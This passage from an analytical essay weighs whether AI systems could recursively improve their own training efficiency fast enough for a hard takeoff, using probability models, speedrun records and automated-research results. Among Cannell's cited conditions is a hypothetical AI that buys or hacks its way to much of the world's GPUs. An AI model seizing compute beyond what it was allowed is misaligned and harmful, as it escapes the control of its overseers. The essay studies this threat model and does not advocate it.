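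These facts seem compatible under Tadepalli's formula. If AI can do 26 per cent of research tasks, it can raise total research effort at most 2.2-fold, however efficient it is. With λ at 0.6, that would make progress only 1.6 times faster. Anthropic's categories don't match the tasks in the model exactly, and people still supervise the work, so this is only a rough check. The formula's limit on research effort rises to 62-fold when AI can do 80 per cent of tasks. A laboratory could therefore see modest gains for a long time and then very large ones, so the lack of a doubling in 2026 is weak evidence about what would happen near full automation.

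Chan and colleagues also draw on *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, which counts acceleration as self-sustaining if AI can speed up its own progress with no growth in human labour, training compute or other outside inputs. They judge that the productivity gains from AI are not yet large enough for this, but that gains from newer systems are probably getting close.

No laboratory has run that test directly, because they all keep adding chips and usually staff. Faster progress at a growing laboratory could come from the extra chips and staff, from a one-off gain as AI takes over more tasks, or from a feedback loop that would continue without either. Chan and colleagues want companies to report how they divide research spending among people, experiments and running AI systems that do research, which would allow better estimates of r. Until companies do, outsiders have to infer r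 from published papers, staff counts and benchmark scores.

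## Whether too many improvements are needed at once

Another argument against a hard takeoff is that every real gain in software comes from a particular change that somebody finds and gets to work, whereas growth equations treat software as one quantity that rises smoothly. Four orders of magnitude is 13.3 doublings, and few single discoveries supply more than one or two. A takeoff would therefore need many discoveries, all made before the deadline and all combined in one program on the same chips. Even if each change is likely to work, the chance that they all work can be small.

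### Versions of the argument

Cannell gives a short version in *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2*. He puts a low probability on four conditions holding together:

- An AI near human level buys or hacks its way to a very large share of the world's GPUs for at least a day.
- Its design is far ahead of what other teams already have.
- Training spread across the planet has no major disadvantage over training in one place.
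- Training a human-level AI takes 1e24 FLOP or less.

He doesn't estimate the probability that all four conditions hold. If they were independent and each had a 50 per cent chance, the chance of all four holding would be about 6 per cent. At 30 per cent each, it would be 0.8 per cent. But the conditions are part of his retraining bound, which covers a takeoff that grows by capturing hardware. A developer that already owns a large cluster and keeps finding better algorithms doesn't need all four.

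Bostrom argued that a hard takeoff might not need many improvements. If programmers lack only one key insight, AI might leap from below human level to far above it once somebody has that insight. Critics find this implausible because intelligence is so many-sided, and they say it fits badly with decades of slow, steady progress. They add that getting the many interacting parts of a capable system to work together takes a lot of trial and error. Together with Cannell's doubts about undiscovered designs, these objections make it unlikely that one enormous improvement exists or that many moderate ones will arrive together.

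The first half of the dilemma is weaker than it sounds, because Gundlach and colleagues estimate that a single idea, the early Transformer, gave 8.5 doublings at large scale.

Alexander Kruel raised the more general question in *Is an Intelligence Explosion a Disjunctive or Conjunctive Event?* An event is conjunctive if several conditions must all hold, so it can't be more probable than the least likely of them. It is disjunctive if any one of several conditions is enough, so it is at least as probable as the most likely of them, as *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models* explains. Kruel was answering a claim that an intelligence explosion is disjunctive because, like the evolution of eyes, it could happen in many ways.

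Kruel's example is a woman called Mary, who will buy something at the supermarket if she is hungry, or thirsty, or needs a coffee machine. Having several possible reasons makes a purchase look likely, but she also needs money, and the shop has to be open. He thinks explosive self-improvement has many hidden requirements like these, and that spelling out the concept would reveal them.

He didn't spell them out, as one reader complained. Another called the choice a false dichotomy, since logicians can rewrite any such statement in either form. Both objections seem right. Whether a takeoff needs too many improvements depends on which ones are essential and how many alternatives the others have.

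### Particular doublings and interchangeable ones

If a takeoff needs 13 particular doublings, and each independently has a 90 per cent chance of success, the chance that all of them succeed is 0.9 to the power 13, or about 25 per cent.

Now suppose that researchers have 40 candidate improvements, that each would double efficiency if it worked, and that any 13 will do. If each works with probability p, then

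chance that exactly i of the 40 work = C(40, i) × p^i × (1 − p)^(40 − i)

where C(40, i) is the number of ways to choose i candidates from 40. Adding this up from i = 13 to i = 40 gives the chance of at least 13 successes. It is 99 per cent if each candidate has a 50 per cent chance. The individual candidates are much less reliable than the 13 required doublings, but 27 of them can fail without doing any harm.

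The result is very sensitive to p. If each candidate has a 35 per cent chance of success, the chance of at least 13 successes is 69 per cent, but at 25 per cent each it is only 18 per cent. Nobody has a real list of 40 candidates, let alone probabilities precise enough to distinguish 25 per cent from 50. *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage* warns that a long list of alternatives can make an event look more likely than it is.

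The candidates also may not be independent. Many of them could depend on one shared fact, such as whether results from small experiments hold in large training runs. The "correlated" column below keeps the average chance of each success the same but makes it depend on whether conditions are good or bad:

- For the 13 required doublings, conditions are good four times in five. Each then has a 99 per cent chance, and otherwise 54 per cent.
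- For candidates that average 50 per cent, good and bad conditions are equally likely, and the chance is 90 or 10 per cent.
- For candidates that average 25 per cent, they are again equally likely, and the chance is 45 or 5 per cent.

The last column returns to independent candidates but supposes that half of those that would work arrive after the deadline.

| What the takeoff needs | Independent | Correlated | Half arrive too late |
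|---|---|---|---|
| 13 particular doublings, 90% each | 25% | 70% | under 0.01% |
| Any 13 of 40, 50% each | 99% | 50% | 18% |
| Any 13 of 40, 25% each | 18% | 48% | 0.1% |

Correlation raises the chance of meeting every requirement on a list, because the failures fall in the same cases and leave more cases in which everything works. It lowers the chance of getting enough successes from a long list of good alternatives, because the spare candidates fail at the same time as the ones they were meant to replace. If the alternatives are poor, correlation raises that chance, because 13 of them would succeed only under good conditions.

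The deadline matters more, and it can also stop researchers from trying every candidate. If each candidate has a 50 per cent chance of success, testing only 30 of the 40 lowers the chance of at least 13 successes to 82 per cent, and testing only 20 lowers it to 13 per cent.

### When gains multiply

These figures assume that 13 doublings always make a factor of 8,192. That is correct when the gains act on different factors of one product, such as

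training time = number of steps × operations per step × time per operation

Halving all three makes training eight times faster.

Gains that each remove part of the same total may not multiply. If a run takes ten hours and a change removes four of them, the run becomes 1.67 times faster. If another change removes a different four hours, two hours remain and the run is five times faster than it was originally, more than the 2.8 times that multiplying the two gains would give. If both changes remove the same four hours, the run is still only 1.67 times faster.

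*Where Is VLA Inference Time Spent?* (2026), a paper on models that control robots, describes a way to test for this. The researchers measure the running time with neither change (T0), with the earlier change alone (T1), with the later change alone (T2) and with both. They compare the last measurement with two predictions:

- T1 × T2/T0, if the later change always saves the same percentage
- T1 − (T0 − T2), if it always saves the same number of milliseconds

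In the ten-hour example, the predictions are 3.6 hours and 2 hours. The researchers call a prediction too optimistic only if the actual time exceeds it by more than 5.3 per cent, because repeated measurements of the same unimproved program differed by up to that much.

A log of successive improvements can't supply all four measurements. *Optimizing Effective Training Time for Large-Scale Recommendation Systems* (2026) reports four reductions in start-up time that add up to exactly 13.2 minutes, or 41 per cent. The engineers measured each reduction from the step before, so the reductions would add up exactly even if the techniques weren't independent, and each technique could have saved a different amount in another order. One change in the same system saves a whole five-minute warm-up, but only while another step, compilation, takes longer than the warm-up. If compilation becomes faster than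 the warm-up, the change saves less.

In tests by Gundlach and colleagues, training improvements gave 3.0 doublings when combined, compared with the 4.4 predicted by multiplying their separate gains. If a takeoff lost the same proportion, the separate gains would have to total about 20 doublings to deliver 13. If each of 40 independent candidates has a 50 per cent chance of working, at least 13 are nearly certain to work, but the chance that at least 20 do is 56 per cent. If each has a 25 per cent chance, the chance of at least 20 is under 0.1 per cent. The estimate of the loss comes from one set of experiments on small models, so the true figure for a frontier laboratory could be quite different.

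### Speed records for a small GPT-2

Keller Jordan's *modded-nanogpt*, a public contest, provides an unusually detailed record of many improvements to one program. Contestants compete to train a small language model in the least time on eight H100s. Training must bring the model's error on a fixed collection of text down to 3.28, which matches a reproduction of the smallest GPT-2. The starting program took 45 minutes.

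*How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* reports that contestants had cut this to 3 minutes by January 2025, a 15-fold gain or 3.9 doublings. The record then hardly moved until July, and the contest looked finished. Over the next three months it fell to 2 minutes 20 seconds. Most of the new ideas came from the post's author, who didn't work in AI and had been studying language models in spare time for six months. So the apparent plateau was poor evidence that no improvements remained.

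The post lists 16 changes from those three months, each of which saved roughly half a second to four seconds. Together they supplied 0.36 doublings. At that rate, 13.3 doublings would take about 590 changes, or one every 17 minutes for a week, or one every 15 hours for a year. With so many small changes, no single failure would matter much, which largely removes the worry that one failed step could block a takeoff. The pace would still be extreme for a week, but perhaps manageable for a year if AIs can test many changes in parallel. The early changes in the contest were much larger, so a takeoff that began with easy gains would need fewer.

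Some of the changes exclude each other. A program that computes attention with Flash Attention 3 no longer uses the older flex attention, so it gains only the difference between them. Flash Attention 3 was also incompatible with several known ways to let attention do nothing when it would add nothing useful, so the author had to devise another. One contestant saved about 1.5 seconds by deleting a layer from the network, which made any earlier work to speed up that layer worthless.

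The sequence of records can't show how much each idea contributes by itself. Rupesh Srivastava (2025), in *modded-nanoGPT-remixed*, tried to find out by combining the ideas differently. The fastest record that used the standard optimiser, Adam, took about 31 minutes. Using a modern network and better settings, Srivastava trained a model with Adam in 10 minutes 15 seconds. A matching version with a newer optimiser, Muon, took 6 minutes 7 seconds.

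So Muon was worth a factor of about 1.7, while the rest of the modern setup was worth about 3 without it. Even this comparison isn't clean, because the two versions still differed in two details of the network, and Srivastava couldn't quickly tune the differences away. He warns that changing components one at a time doesn't fully measure their effects, because they interact.

*Measuring the dark energy of AI progress*, by a co-author of the paper by Gundlach and colleagues, puts the contest's total gain at roughly 30-fold, or 4.9 doublings. Nearly all of it came from using fewer operations. Better use of the hardware contributed a factor of only about 1.1 because the starting program was already well tuned. A parallel contest used a larger model, with 350 million weights instead of 124 million. Most of the gain there came in essentially one step, when contestants carried over what had worked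 on the small model.

That makes a takeoff more plausible, because a whole set of improvements can move to a larger model together. But the larger model was only about three times the size, and Jordan has said that some of the tricks probably won't scale. The post's author suspects that some of them work only at one particular size, but still considers it entirely possible that efficiency will improve by several more orders of magnitude before it levels off, at least if contestants are allowed to change the network more radically.

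Automated systems have begun to do this kind of stacking:

- *InfraRSI* (2026) describes an automated loop that combined changes to settings, communication between chips and low-level code. It sped up training by a factor of 1.83 on average over four workloads, which is 0.87 doublings, and raised average utilisation from 17.4 to 30 per cent.
- *Auto-Research Arena* (2026) reports that ideas from separate automated searches improved a larger model when a further search combined them. The searches had pursued different goals, such as fewer weights or shorter training. The records show where each idea came from, but not how much it contributed.
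- In Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026), AI agents spent two weeks on a version of the contest that mainly allows changes to the optimiser and its settings. In about 10,000 runs, they cut the number of training steps from 2,990 to 2,930, a gain of 2 per cent or 0.03 doublings.

The agents in the last example used the equivalent of only about 40 GPUs and worked on a part of the program that people had already improved a great deal. Even so, their result is a reason not to assume that thousands of quick experiments will produce a doubling. The other two examples are better evidence that automated researchers can combine improvements, but they don't yet show that automated researchers can combine enough of them.

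### The multiple-stage fallacy

Yudkowsky objects to the way people often multiply probabilities to show that something is unlikely, and calls the mistake the multiple-stage fallacy. Jeff Kaufman (2016), in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, quotes three complaints from him:

- People use the ordinary probability of each stage, when they should use its probability given that every earlier stage has succeeded.
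- They overlook other routes, so some of the stages aren't really necessary.
- They tend to give each stage a middling probability, so a sceptic can make anything look improbable by listing enough stages.

One of Yudkowsky's examples was the forecaster Nate Silver, who had listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to survive to win the Republican nomination. Trump won it. Yudkowsky thinks Silver had probably not imagined how much his view of Trump, and of the world, would change if he saw Trump win the early stages.

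His other example was Kaufman's own estimate of whether people frozen after death could later be revived. Kaufman replied that he had used conditional probabilities, saw only one main route to success, and had wanted the answer to be yes. He granted that it is hard to fully imagine the earlier steps having succeeded, so he trusts such estimates less. But he defended the method because it makes people think through the steps. Businesses routinely use it to predict how many website visitors will buy something, and Kaufman says it works better than guessing the final figure.

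Multiplication itself is no fallacy, since

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B, given A) × P(C, given A and B)

always holds. The errors come from the numbers people put in. Suppose the first of 13 doublings has a 70 per cent chance, and each success halves the remaining chance of failure, so the next has 85 per cent, the one after that 92.5 per cent, and so on. All 13 then succeed with probability 51 per cent. Using 70 per cent throughout gives 1 per cent.

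In a takeoff, an early success would make later ones more likely by letting the AI do more research on the same chips, but it would also make them less likely by using up some of the easier ideas. Asking which effect is larger is much the same as asking whether r, the returns to software research, is above 1. The stacking argument can't settle that question, because it relies on a fixed chance for every doubling.

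Using a doubling as the unit is also arbitrary. If each gain has a 90 per cent chance of succeeding, the chance that all succeed is 66 per cent for four tenfold gains, 25 per cent for 13 doublings, and less than one in a million for 133 gains of a tenth of a doubling, though all three describe the same four OOM. The 25 per cent therefore means very little unless there really are 13 separate improvements that can each fail and have no replacement.

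Yudkowsky's complaint about overlooked routes is stronger here than in Kaufman's case, because Kaufman saw one main way to revive a frozen person, while the speed records alone show dozens of ways to speed up training. But the complaint applies only to stages that have alternatives.

### Which conditions have substitutes

A takeoff on existing hardware has three requirements that nothing else can substitute for. The AI needs access to a large amount of computation throughout. The improvement loop has to run fast enough to complete the necessary rounds before the deadline, which is why Ord gives generation time a central role. The software ceiling has to be at least four orders of magnitude above the starting point.

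Each of the three requirements is less demanding than some versions of the argument suggest. The developer doesn't need most of the world's GPUs if its own cluster is large enough. A fast loop doesn't need a full training run in every round, although a one-week takeoff on a cluster like today's would depend on shortcuts such as fine-tuning. The ceiling only needs to be above 4 OOM, so 5 OOM would be enough, as would Forethought's 12, although progress might slow as it approached the lower ceiling.

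The other conditions on Cannell's list have substitutes or drop out:

| Condition | What could replace it |
|---|---|
| Control of a very large share of the world's GPUs | The developer's own cluster |
| Efficient training across the planet | Training in one place |
| Human-level training for 1e24 FLOP or less | More chips or more efficient training |
| A design far ahead of other teams | Nothing, but a takeoff can happen without it |

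A hard takeoff doesn't require a large lead over rivals, which affects whether one AI could overpower everyone else rather than whether its capability rises quickly. It also doesn't require any particular algorithm, as long as others can supply the same gain. A large enough one-off jump in research speed can even partly substitute for returns above 1.

An estimate therefore needs both calculations. The 99 per cent chance that at least 13 of 40 candidates work applies only if the three required conditions hold. If the chance that all three hold were 30 per cent, the total would be about 30 per cent, however many candidates researchers added to the list. A high ceiling also makes each candidate more likely to work, so an estimate counts the same doubt twice if it lowers each candidate's chance because the ceiling might be low and then multiplies by the chance that the ceiling is high.
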